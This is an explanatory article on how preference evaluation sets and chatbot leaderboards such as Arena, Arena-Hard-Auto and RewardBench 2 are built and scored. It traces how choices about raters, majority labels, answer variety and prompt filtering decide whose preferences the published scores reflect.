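# How preference evaluation sets for language models decide whose preferences count

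## How a preference evaluation set is built and scored

A preference evaluation set is a collection of prompts, usually stored with several answers to each prompt and a record of which answer people preferred. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, run their models on these sets to find out how well the answers suit readers. A test can store the right answer to a sum or a coding problem, but there is no single right way to help someone write a letter to a landlord, so the test's builders ask people, or a language model in their place, to choose the answer they prefer. The public usually sees the result as one score per model or as a place on a leaderboard, which ranks the models.

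People do not all like the same answers. Turning their choices into a published number takes many decisions about whose choices to collect, which to keep and how to add them up. Together, these decisions are called curation.

### From raw prompts to a ranking

The order varies and some sets skip a step, but the work goes roughly like this:

1. The curators collect prompts. They take them from logs of real chatbot use, write them, or let visitors to a website type whatever they like.
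2. Language models answer each prompt. One prompt with two answers to compare is a preference pair.
3. The curators recruit raters, who may be paid workers, volunteers or the same people who typed the prompts. Together the raters form the rater pool.
4. The curators select the prompts to keep. They drop duplicates and prompts that look trivial or unsafe, and sometimes prompts on which the raters disagreed.
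5. They reduce the ratings of each pair to one label. If five people rated a pair and three chose answer A, the set stores A as correct, and A is the majority label.
6. They score models, either by how often a model's answer wins a comparison (its win rate) or by how often the model's choice matches the stored label.
7. They publish the scores.

Somebody who reads only the published score learns nothing about steps 3 to 5.

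### Three kinds of set

The best-known product of this process is a live voting site, Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types any prompt, two models with hidden names answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the names after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes in the site's other mode, where visitors can see which models they are comparing, do not count towards the ranking. In text chats, only the person who wrote the prompt votes on a pair, so each vote goes straight into the statistics without a majority label. By 22 November 2026, Arena (2026) had 9,241,799 votes on 427 text models. A live site has no fixed set of prompts, but its operators face nearly all the same decisions as the builders of a fixed set, and its logs supply prompts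 for other sets.

Live votes are slow and expensive to gather, so developers also use fixed prompt sets with an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such set, Arena-Hard-Auto, which was made by cutting 200,000 Arena prompts down to 500. The model under test answers every prompt, and a judge such as GPT-4-Turbo compares each answer with a baseline model's on a five-point scale. Each pair is judged twice, with the order of the answers swapped, because position can affect the judgment. The resulting 1,000 judgments cost about $20. Human votes are used only to check the final ranking of models, which had a 98.6% correlation with the ranking from Arena's votes. This is good evidence that the judge reproduces the ranking from pooled votes, but it doesn't show how well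 the judge represents voters who disagreed with that ranking.

The third product tests reward models. A reward model is trained on human preferences to give answers a numerical score. Developers use those scores to train chatbots, so a bias in the reward model can spread to everything trained with it. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, most with four answers, one of which is stored as correct. The reward model passes an item if it gives that answer the highest score; guessing would score 25%. For factual questions, two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate, and for precise instructions ("answer without the letter u") a program checked the answers. Most of the stored answers were chosen without a human vote, partly because Malik and colleagues wanted to avoid labels that reflect somebody's taste. The set also includes 102 prompts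 with several equally good answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, and on these a reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one. Few sets allow for more than one good answer even to this extent, and equally correct facts are an easier case than differences in taste.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

Win rates have an obvious flaw: a model that has met only weak opponents looks strong. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, as does Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which introduced a rival voting site. It gives each AI model one strength score, s, and predicts comparisons from the difference between scores:

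P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

If two models have equal scores, each has a one-half probability of winning. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss. A program searches for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The site first used Elo ratings, the system from chess, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains the change. Elo gives recent games more weight because chess players improve, but most language models stay the same after release, so the order of the votes should not matter.

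Arena still reports its scores on a chess-like scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Dividing points by 400 and multiplying by 2.303, the natural logarithm of ten, converts them back to the scale of s. In the November ranking, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, well outside the top fifteen, had 1,458. The gap of 69 points becomes 0.397, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.397)) is 0.598, so the formula predicts that Gemini wins about 60 votes in 100 against DeepSeek. It predicts a 51 to 49 split between first and second place, which were 7 points apart.

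Small gaps can also come from chance. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. They also found that Arena had let some companies test many versions in private and publish only the best score; Meta tested 27 before its Llama 4 release. A company can thus rise slightly in the rankings without any change in voters' preferences. Under the Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy of April 2026, companies may still test several versions, but a score from private testing stays marked as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

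The 60% could mean either that every voter leans slightly towards Gemini, or that 60% of voters always prefer it and 40% never do. One strength score per model cannot distinguish these cases, and *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) treats the single score as fundamentally at odds with varied preferences.

### Sixty people against forty

In the second case, suppose a hundred people compare a short answer and a detailed one for each prompt in a set. Sixty always prefer the short answer and forty always prefer the detailed one. The majority label is then "short" on every prompt, so a model that always writes short answers matches every label, and a model that always writes detailed ones matches none.

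| Model | People who get the kind of answer they prefer | Score against majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 60 of 100 | 100% |
| Always detailed | 40 of 100 | 0% |
| Suits each person | 100 of 100 | 60% |

The scores turn a 60/40 split among people into 100/0, and would have done the same with a 51/49 split. The last row describes a model that knows who is asking and gives each person the kind of answer they like, with all hundred people sending equal numbers of prompts. Everyone is satisfied with this model, yet it scores 40 points lower than the short model, which gives forty people the kind of answer they don't like every time. If the curators had counted individual votes instead of assigning a majority label, the short model would have beaten the detailed one by 60% to 40%, and the minority's share would at least have appeared in the scores.

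Nobody's tastes are quite this regular, and on a real set the losing side changes from prompt to prompt, so the losses are spread over more people. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a user who is in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style all at once. Suppose each of these traits splits people 60/40, independently of the others. Then 6.4% of people (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) are in the minority on all three. Only 21.6% are in the majority on all three, so a model that follows the majority on every trait fully suits about one person in five. Real traits probably go together to some extent, which would raise the 21.6%.

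A single label can also discard answers that most raters found acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 20 Malaysians judge answers to 107 prompts on matters where background might affect what counts as a good answer. Each prompt had three answers, and three people marked each answer as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were accepted by two or more of the three judges, so a set that stores one winner would discard an answer with majority support. That percentage is high largely because the raters accepted 65% of all the answers. If they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of the prompts would have given the same result. The 79% figure is a sound measure of what one-winner labels leave out when raters may approve several answers, but it is weak evidence for the paper's larger claim that the lost answers reflect distinct cultural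 outlooks.

### What "minority" can mean

The forty people in the example are a minority in one sense only, and it is easy to slide from that sense into others.

Minority users, in the sense that matters for a score, are people whose preference on an item or set of items differs from that of most raters counted. The forty who wanted more detail were outvoted in this way. Such people may belong to any nation, age or party, and they may be in the majority on another prompt. A group can also be a minority because it is small in the world, like speakers of Icelandic, or small in the data. Spanish is among the most widely spoken languages, but Chiang and colleagues reported that it made up less than 2% of Arena's conversations up to January 2024, while English made up 77%.

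These conditions can occur together or separately. If most people in the world like detailed answers but sixty of the raters like short ones, the view most people hold will be a minority view in the set. This is hard to check because the data often don't show who the raters are. For example, *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) had to sort voters by the language of their prompts, the only group marker available, because Arena's public data have no demographic information.

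### Whose weight goes up or down

Curation steps mostly make some people's preferences count for more and others' for less, though few exclude anyone's preferences entirely. The question for each step is therefore whose preferences it gives more or less weight.

How votes are counted also affects whose preferences count. Arena invites people to vote as often as they like. If each of the forty people in the example who prefer detailed answers votes three times and each of the other sixty votes once, detailed answers win by 120 votes to 60. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) warns that pooled rankings may follow the values of the more active or dominant groups. The source of the votes matters too. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* notes that these lean towards longer and harder prompts and towards coding,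 so the change presumably gave more weight to people who use chatbots for code.

Averaging also shifts weight between kinds of request, and so between the people who make them. The final score on RewardBench 2 is the plain average of the scores in six subject areas of unequal size. The area on precise instructions has 160 prompts and the one on staying on topic has 495, so each prompt about precise instructions counts about three times as much as one about staying on topic. Malik and colleagues had no group of users in mind when they averaged the scores this way.

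Some steps in building and scoring a set give weight to the curator's taste rather than the majority's, and style control on Arena is the clearest case. Voters there tend to favour long answers with headings, bold type and lists. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that a win due to length raises the estimated effect of length rather than the model's score. With these terms added, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

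There is a good case for adjusting for length, since a company can make answers longer without making them more correct. But suppose sixty voters in a hundred want the detail because they are learning a subject and the short answer leaves them stuck. The adjustment aims to give equal scores to two models that differ only in length, so the scores would not reflect those sixty voters' preference. The curators decided to treat a liking for length as a distortion to remove, and they acknowledged that what counts as a distorting factor is "to some extent up to our interpretation".

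## Choosing the raters and the answers they compare

Curators shape a score when they choose who rates the answers and which answers those raters see, before they adjust any votes for length or style. Every later step depends on these choices.

### Where the raters come from

Anyone can vote on Arena. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people, and LMSYS, the research group that ran it, expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. LMSYS was guessing, because Arena's data don't show who the voters are, a gap that *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) criticises. The votes matter commercially. According to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), every major AI lab uses the leaderboard, and Arena's paid evaluation service brings in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year.

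The French government runs a similar site, compar:IA, whose users are very different from Arena's. When *compar:IA* (2026) counted 250,000 votes, about 89% of the site's data were in French, whereas French made up less than 2% of Arena's conversations two years earlier. People who write in French therefore have far more influence on compar:IA's ranking than on Arena's.

Other curators pay crowd workers, which gives them more control over who takes part, but the number of workers can be tiny. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's HH dataset, a collection of judgments about which answers are helpful and harmless, has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people. Just 28 of those people supplied most of the comparisons, an average of at least 3,000 each.

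Some curators screen their raters for expertise. Others rate answers themselves, as in part of MT-Bench, an early chatbot test. A few projects, such as the HUMAINE study, recruit raters by demographic group to compare the groups.

Recruiting a cross-section of the public is difficult. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, wanted the raters for their dataset, Community Alignment, to match chatbot users in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They paid $28 to $90 an hour. All raters needed some English, because the instructions were in English and auditors had to read the raters' explanations. This requirement unintentionally excluded people such as Brazilians who speak only Portuguese. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Among the Indian raters, 69% were men and 74% were under 35, while 77% of the American raters had at least a post-secondary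 degree. A second round of recruitment and a balanced subset of 2,215 of the 3,603 raters brought age, gender and ethnicity close to the targets, but education levels still did not match.

### Experts and crowds on the same pairs

To check its voters against experts, LMSYS had graduate students at Berkeley judge a sample of Arena comparisons again. When GPT-4-Turbo faced the much weaker Llama-2-13B, two students agreed with each other 90% of the time and with the voters 73% and 78% of the time. LMSYS attributed most of this gap to voters missing factual errors. The students were told to check facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each item, so their task differed from a casual visitor's. Both groups preferred GPT-4-Turbo by a wide margin, with voters choosing it 81% of the time and the students 87% to 89%.

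*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), by an independent researcher, made a much larger comparison using MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 preference pairs from six models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts had rated every pair. The two experts disagreed with each other half the time, which makes it hard to say what "the experts" preferred, so Jha concentrated on the 2,885 pairs where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other.

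The experts' label differed from the crowd's on 23.6% of these pairs. The groups named opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie. Results were similar for MT-Bench. On 246 items where each group was unanimous, its authors and recruited experts gave different labels 30.5% of the time and named opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

Jha calls the 9.2% a floor, since pairs on which people agree are probably easier. But those 265 pairs are only 2.5% of the whole dataset, which is the reversal rate if a split group counts as a tie. If split votes go to the first answer instead, the rate is 29.8%.

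It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from expertise. Two new experts would sometimes contradict the first two, but MultiPref can't show how often because it has only two experts per pair of answers. The 9.2% is good evidence that labels depend on which people the curators hired, but weaker evidence that experts as a group want something different from crowd workers.

Even so, in both datasets the six models ranked in the same order whichever group supplied the labels. This can happen because reversals in opposite directions cancel out in the average. If a change of raters reverses nine of a model's hundred comparisons, turning five losses into wins and four wins into losses, its win rate rises by only one point.

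Reversals do not cancel in this way when a test checks each label separately, as reward-model tests do. A reward model that matched the experts on all 2,885 pairs would score 76.4% against the crowd's labels, so it would appear to be wrong about a quarter of the time.

### From six models to twenty

A ranking can also stay the same with different raters if its models are too far apart to swap places. Jha tried to work out how much of the stability came from these gaps.

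Replacing the experts' labels with the crowd's changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Two models next to each other in the ranking swap places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. If the changes are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points. Two models 0.8 points apart then have a 38% chance of swapping, compared with 5% for models 4.3 points apart.

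Jha then imagined larger leaderboards, with the models spread evenly over the same range of about 20 points. The more models there are, the smaller the gaps:

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Chance that a given pair of neighbours swaps | Chance that at least one model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | about 6.4% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | about 20% | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | about 34% | 0.9997 |

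Six models make five pairs of neighbours, each with a 93.6% chance of keeping its order. The chance that all five keep their order is 0.936⁵, or 0.72, so the chance that at least one does not is 0.28. The same calculation gives the other two results.

The calculation assumes that shifts in other models' scores would be about as large as those measured on the six models, and that the shifts are independent and bell-shaped. As a check, Jha resampled the real data at random and found that at least one model moved in 28% of the samples, the same as the calculated figure for six models. This is weak support because the match looks like a coincidence. The calculated figure is for evenly spaced models, but the real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. By Jha's formula, the closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping, so the chance of any change in the ranking must be at least 38%. With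 the real gaps, the multiplication gives about 62%.

The result for twenty models doesn't depend much on the size of the shifts. If the shifts were half as large, the chance that at least one model changes rank would fall from 0.86 to about one in three for ten models, but would still be about 0.99 for twenty. This condition is easy to meet, however, because a swap between eleventh and twelfth place is enough.

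Scores on real leaderboards can be even closer. In Arena's ranking for 16–22 November, only 2 points separated seventh place from tenth, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 2-point lead means winning 50.3% of votes. If a different group of voters shifted win rates as much as the change of raters did in MultiPref, the order of those four models would be close to random. Treating gaps within the margin of error as ties helps, but that margin accounts only for chance. More votes from the same group shrink the margin but don't reduce the effect of who was recruited.

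The tie-breaking rule can matter too. Jha tried five ways of handling split votes, and one hypothetical rule moved four of the six models in the ranking. Jha attributes this to a lopsided dataset in which the second answer won far more often than the first. All of these results come from one researcher's study of two datasets with six models each. A dataset with twenty or more models would be a much better test.

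### LLM judges and the crowd

Jha also gave 2,500 MultiPref pairs to three LLM judges, two Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models. All three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts. On pairs where it gave the same verdict whichever answer came first, the largest Qwen judge matched the crowd's label 53.8% of the time and the experts' 46.9%. The gaps for the other two judges were 5.2 and 3.7 points.

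The evidence is weaker under the main method Jha had chosen in advance, which kept all the pairs. The gaps were then 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and for two of the judges the margin of error included zero. The direction was the same every time, so the most likely explanation is a small but real lean towards the crowd. This may be because developers train such models on preferences bought from crowd workers, though Jha has not tested this. A claim that a judge "agrees with humans" 80% of the time is incomplete without a description of those humans.

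### Answers that nobody generated

Even ideal raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If both answers are secular, a religious rater will pick the warmer or better-written one, and the dataset will record a preference about style.

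Voters on Arena have slightly more choice because they can press "both are bad", but they can't say what was missing. Analysts may also discard these votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of compar:IA, kept only the votes with a winner.

Voters usually have little say over which models they compare. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), Arena picks both models and changes how often each appears. On compar:IA, 72% of the votes with a winner came from random pairs and 19% from pairs users selected. Choosing the models helps voters only if the models give different answers.

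Zhang and colleagues tested whether they do. They first needed to know what people would choose from a wider range of answers, so they wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and "What are some productivity hacks?" They varied the answers to each prompt along one scale of values. For 70% of the prompts, they used one of two scales that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, authority) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress autonomy and tolerance.

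Each prompt had four answers: one from each end of its scale, a balanced one, and the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the five countries, nationally representative by age, gender, education and region. Each person chose a favourite answer to 20 of the prompts, usually in their own language. A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival one 0. A person's score on each scale was the average for their choices, and the spread of these scores measured the variation in preferences.

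The scores were spread widely and in much the same way in all five countries, with most people near the middle and sizeable groups in all four corners. Adding raters from another country would therefore have added less variety on these scales than one might expect.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same prompts in English, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. On answers the researchers had labelled themselves, GPT-4o's judgments matched their labels 80% to 91% of the time. Nearly all the models scored toward the secular-rational and self-expression ends of the two scales. To compare the models with people, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each scale and found that only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

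Participants often liked the default Llama answer best, so the 41% figure does not mean that chatbots please only 41% of people. Americans chose the default most often, 61% of the time, and Indians least often, 35%. The main analysis excluded these choices because the default usually leaned secular-rational or self-expression, which gave that side two of the four options. Including the default moved scores towards self-expression, but many people still preferred survival-oriented answers, and the traditional scale stayed balanced.

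Excluding so many choices also makes the individual scores imprecise. If the scales had similar numbers of prompts, each American saw about seven prompts per scale, and about three choices remained after the exclusions. Averages of three choices would vary widely between people even if everyone chose at random. The spread among people is therefore probably smaller than it appears, but the survey is still strong evidence that many people will choose a kind of answer that models seldom write.

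Curators often get several candidate answers by asking a model the same question repeatedly and letting chance vary the wording. Averaged over the models, only 15% of sets of four such answers had at least one traditional answer, and 30% had at least one survival-oriented answer. If the answers in a set are independent, the 15% figure implies that a rater comparing two answers would see a traditional one in about 8% of comparisons. The share would be somewhat higher if traditional answers cluster on a few prompts. Increasing the randomness did not reliably produce more variety in values.

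### How alike the models are

Developers have since replaced the 21 models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Other work suggests that similar answers are a wider problem, but its size is disputed. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each write 50 answers to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with related meanings. The average similarity between answers from different models was 71% to 82%. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

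Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, 2026) object that Jiang and colleagues compared these figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated prompts, which is about 11%. Two answers to the same prompt are about 70% similar even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question. Even so, pairs more than 80% similar were two to three times as common in the original data as among answers with different ideas.

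Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. At that rate, two answers picked at random would both use a river about 65% of the time, and a voter who preferred a different metaphor could not vote for one. People might use a river just as often, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. The researchers tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

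### Asking for answers that differ

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling as a remedy, in which having one kind of answer in a set should make another of the same kind less likely. They do this by asking one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

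They also tested whether a model could learn a preference from such sets. They took prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset, and had GPT-4o play a rater who always favoured one end of a scale, such as traditional values. They trained Llama models on GPT-4o's choices and measured how often the trained model's answers were more traditional than the original's, with 50% meaning no change. The table gives the results for the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained with direct preference optimization, a common method that makes the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

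| Source of the four answers | Win rate for traditional values | Win rate for survival values |
|---|---|---|
| One model, asked repeatedly | 49% | 51% |
| 21 different models | 56% | 62% |
| One model, asked for diverse values | 81% | 81% |

The simulated rater's preference was the same in every row. The model hardly learned it from ordinary answers, and drawing on 21 models helped only a little. GPT-4o both labelled the data and scored the results, so the exact win rates may be somewhat inaccurate, but the gap between rows is too large to be explained by errors in its scoring. However, the diverse answers did worse than those from 21 models (43% against 49%) when the researchers showed the small model ten examples of survival-oriented choices instead of training it.

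Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons. They acknowledge that their case for the method is weaker than their case that ordinary sampling fails, because they measured its benefits on only two scales of values. In an earlier pilot with about 200 people per country, they let participants describe the answer they wanted when none of those offered suited them. This is the most direct way to avoid limiting people to the answers offered, but somebody then has to read and sort the replies.

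A more varied set of answers isn't neutral either. A curator who wants both religious and secular replies to a bereaved user still has to decide how many of each to include. If three of the four replies are secular, the secular raters will split their votes among them, and the single religious reply could come first with a minority of the votes.

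## Selecting prompts by clustering, quality scores and deduplication

Raters can judge answers only to the prompts that curators keep. If a set has no prompts about looking after an elderly parent, a model can give carers poor advice without lowering its score, even if many of the raters are carers.

Curators usually have far more prompts than they can use. In 2024, Li and colleagues used an automatic method called BenchBuilder to select the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard-Auto from a pool of 200,000. They describe the method in enough detail to work out which kinds of prompt it overrepresents or underrepresents relative to the pool.

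### From 200,000 prompts to 500

BenchBuilder has five steps:

1. It removes duplicates, conversations of more than one turn and anything that isn't in English.
2. It sorts the remaining prompts into about 4,000 topics.
3. GPT-4-Turbo gives each prompt one point for each of seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity.
4. BenchBuilder discards prompts with fewer than six points and topics that average less than five. Over 500 topics survive.
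5. It picks 250 of the surviving topics at random and draws two prompts from each.

An earlier account, LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), gives a stricter rule that topics must average at least six points and reports that 250 did.

The first step removes every prompt that isn't in English, which excludes people who write only in other languages. If the pool was 77% English, like Arena's early conversations, this step removed about 46,000 prompts before quality scoring. Li and colleagues say they chose English because they knew it best, and they hope to add other languages.

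### Sorting prompts by meaning

To find topics, BenchBuilder turns each prompt into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Prompts with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so "Fix my SQL query" is placed near "Why does this database join return every row twice?", although the two share hardly any words. Distances between such long lists are hard to use for grouping, so a program called UMAP shortens the lists while keeping similar prompts close together as far as possible. LMSYS used the same tools on Arena's prompts and reduced each list to five numbers.

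HDBSCAN, a clustering program, then finds the crowded parts of the map. It measures how close each prompt is to its nearest neighbours, then links the closest prompts first, then those farther apart. A group becomes a topic if it stays together over a wide range of distances and contains a minimum number of prompts, which the curator sets. LMSYS set the minimum at 32.

Some prompts don't end up in any topic. Suppose twenty people each submit one prompt about keeping reindeer. A topic needs at least 32 prompts, so these can't form their own. They may join a larger topic if they lie close to one, such as livestock, but otherwise HDBSCAN labels them as noise. BenchBuilder draws its test prompts from topics, so noise can't reach the test unless the curators move it to the nearest topic or treat all of it as one extra topic. Li and colleagues don't mention doing either.

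They also don't give the minimum topic size. With 4,000 topics and at most 200,000 prompts, the average topic had no more than 50 prompts, so many were probably close to the minimum. With slightly different settings, the clustering would have labeled some of these topics as noise.

### Equal shares for unequal topics

BenchBuilder takes two prompts from each topic it samples, so each of these topics makes up 0.4% of the 500-prompt test, regardless of its size in the pool. The table assumes that all the prompts in a topic pass the quality filter.

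| Prompts in the topic | Share of the pool | Share of the test if drawn | Chance for each prompt if drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10% | 0.4% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2,000 | 1% | 0.4% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 40 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 1 in 20 |

The largest topic shrinks to a twenty-fifth of its former share and the smallest grows twentyfold, so a prompt in the smallest topic is 500 times as likely to be selected for the test as one in the largest. The 20,000-prompt topic is hypothetical, since the largest one LMSYS found held only about 1% of Arena's prompts, but the gain for small topics is realistic. If Li and colleagues had drawn 500 prompts at random, a topic with 40 prompts would have appeared in about one test in ten. Under BenchBuilder, it has a nearly even chance of appearing if it passes the filter.

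This may help people with unusual interests, but the effect depends on how the program divides prompts into topics. LMSYS's map had separate topics for Python games, C++ multi-threading, SQL databases and basic Python, which together made up 0.9% of prompts. Poetry writing was a single topic with 1.1%. If BenchBuilder selected all five topics, it would take eight programming prompts and two poetry prompts, although poetry prompts were more common. Each of those programming prompts would be about five times as likely to be chosen as each poetry prompt.

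### The seven qualities

Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo label 75,000 Arena prompts to see how common each quality was.

| Quality | Share of prompts that have it |
|---|---|
| Real-world application | 87.9% |
| Domain knowledge | 63.4% |
| Specificity | 57.3% |
| Technical accuracy | 39.0% |
| Complexity | 35.0% |
| Problem-solving | 34.9% |
| Creativity | 26.1% |

Only 17.9% of the prompts had six or more of the seven qualities, and 0.2% had all seven, so nearly every prompt that passes lacks exactly one.

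This makes the filter narrower than the list suggests. A request for a eulogy that will make a grandmother's friends laugh may be specific, complex, creative and useful in the real world, and it may require knowledge of how funerals work. But it needs neither technical accuracy nor problem-solving in BenchBuilder's sense, so it can't score more than five points. The same is true of most requests for comfort and many questions about taste or manners.

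Filtering topics by their average score removes still more prompts. Over 500 of about 4,000 topics remained. A topic of greetings averaged 2.7 points and one on American presidents 3.2, compared with 5.5 for image processing. Li and colleagues give "Flirty Texting Strategies" as an example of a low-scoring topic. The filter also removes a demanding prompt if most of the other prompts in its topic are simple.

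A topic with 40 prompts thus goes from 0.02% of the pool to either 0.4% of the test or nothing, depending largely on its subject. People who ask about an obscure programming language can gain a lot of weight, while an equally small number who ask about mourning customs probably lose the little they had. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024) found in *WildBench* that coding and debugging made up over 57% of Arena-Hard-Auto. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their quality criteria may favour technical subjects.

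GPT-4-Turbo's labels on 200 prompts matched the majority verdict of three other language models 85.6% of the time. This shows that the models apply the criteria in much the same way, but the check included no human judgments. The error rate also matters because the cut-off is strict. If each quality is labeled with 85.6% accuracy and the errors are independent, all seven labels are right for only about a third of prompts (0.856⁷ = 0.34), and one wrong label can move a prompt across the cut-off.

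Filters for difficulty can also favour people who write at length. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), a test for image generators, has 310 prompts that average 2,522 characters, about four times the average in a training set from the same pool. Its selection rule favours prompts that break down into many separate checks, which short requests don't do.

### Clear questions and separated models

BenchBuilder's definition of specificity requires a well-defined output "without leaving any ambiguity". This makes models easier to compare, since responses to a bare "hi" reveal little about which model is better, and a judge may mistake an unexpected reading of an ambiguous prompt for a bad answer. But ambiguous prompts are also the ones on which people's preferences can differ most. "Suggest a film for tonight" has no well-defined output because the right film depends on who is asking.

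The second pressure is that developers use the test to find out which of two similar models is better. Li and colleagues therefore measured separability, the percentage of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. Of the 190 pairs among 20 models, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 166, or 87.4%, while MT-Bench, which has only 80 prompts, separated 43.

A prompt helps to separate two models if one of them usually wins on it. The number of independent comparisons needed to tell a win rate p from an even split, with 95% confidence, is roughly

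n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / (p − 0.5)²

Separating two models takes about 12 comparisons if one wins 75% of the time, and about 380 if it wins 55%. If people are evenly divided between the two models' answers, no number of votes will separate the models, and the prompts will look useless even if every voter has a strong preference.

LMSYS found large differences between topics when it compared GPT-4 with a weaker model, Llama-2-70B, on 30 prompts per topic. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python games and 53.3% on film recommendations. The two models might recommend films equally well, or their recommendations might suit different viewers. The win rate doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, so it isn't enough reason to leave out film prompts.

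However, an LLM judge did the scoring in both cases, and a single judge can have consistent preferences even where people disagree. If the judge always prefers the longer answer, a prompt that divides people may still separate models very well. Separability therefore favours prompts on which the judge is consistent, and people often, but not always, agree on those prompts too. Preferences can also differ on technical prompts. LMSYS compared two judges on the same coding questions and found that Claude 3 Opus sometimes chose the answer that taught the user most, while GPT-4-Turbo chose the most practical one.

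Selecting prompts for Arena-Hard-Auto brought its ranking of models much closer to Arena's than random selection did, but only slightly increased the share of model pairs it could separate. Li and colleagues drew two sets of 500 prompts at random from Arena and scored the same 20 models on them. The random sets separated 75% and 76% of the pairs, compared with 81% for Arena-Hard-Auto in that test. Their rankings had correlations of 65% and 73% with the ranking from Arena's votes, compared with 95% for Arena-Hard-Auto.

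This seems odd because random prompts resemble what Arena's voters ask. Chance may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. A more likely reason is that GPT-4-Turbo predicts voters' preferences well on technical questions but badly on the everyday ones that the filter removes. If so, the filter makes the judge look more representative by removing the prompts on which it is a poor substitute for people. Li and colleagues' checks compare rankings of models, so they don't establish whether people also disagree more about the discarded prompts.

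The choice of voters also raises Arena-Hard-Auto's published correlation with Arena's rankings. Its ranking had a 93.2% correlation with the ranking from all of Arena's English votes. When Li and colleagues compared it only with votes on hard English prompts, the kind that BenchBuilder keeps, the correlation rose to 96.7%. Adjusting both rankings for style raised it to the widely quoted 98.6%, which therefore measures agreement with people who ask that kind of question.

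### The second version

LMArena (now Arena) released version 2.0 of *Arena-Hard-Auto* in about spring 2025, and its page for the dataset lists the last update as 1 May 2025. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a new language model, describes version 2.0 as containing 500 hard prompts on software and mathematics and 250 on creative writing.

The new creative writing section brings back some of what selecting for the seven qualities had kept out, since a poem rarely needs technical accuracy. Creative writing makes up a third of the prompts because the curators chose to give it that share. They added no such section for requests for advice or comfort.

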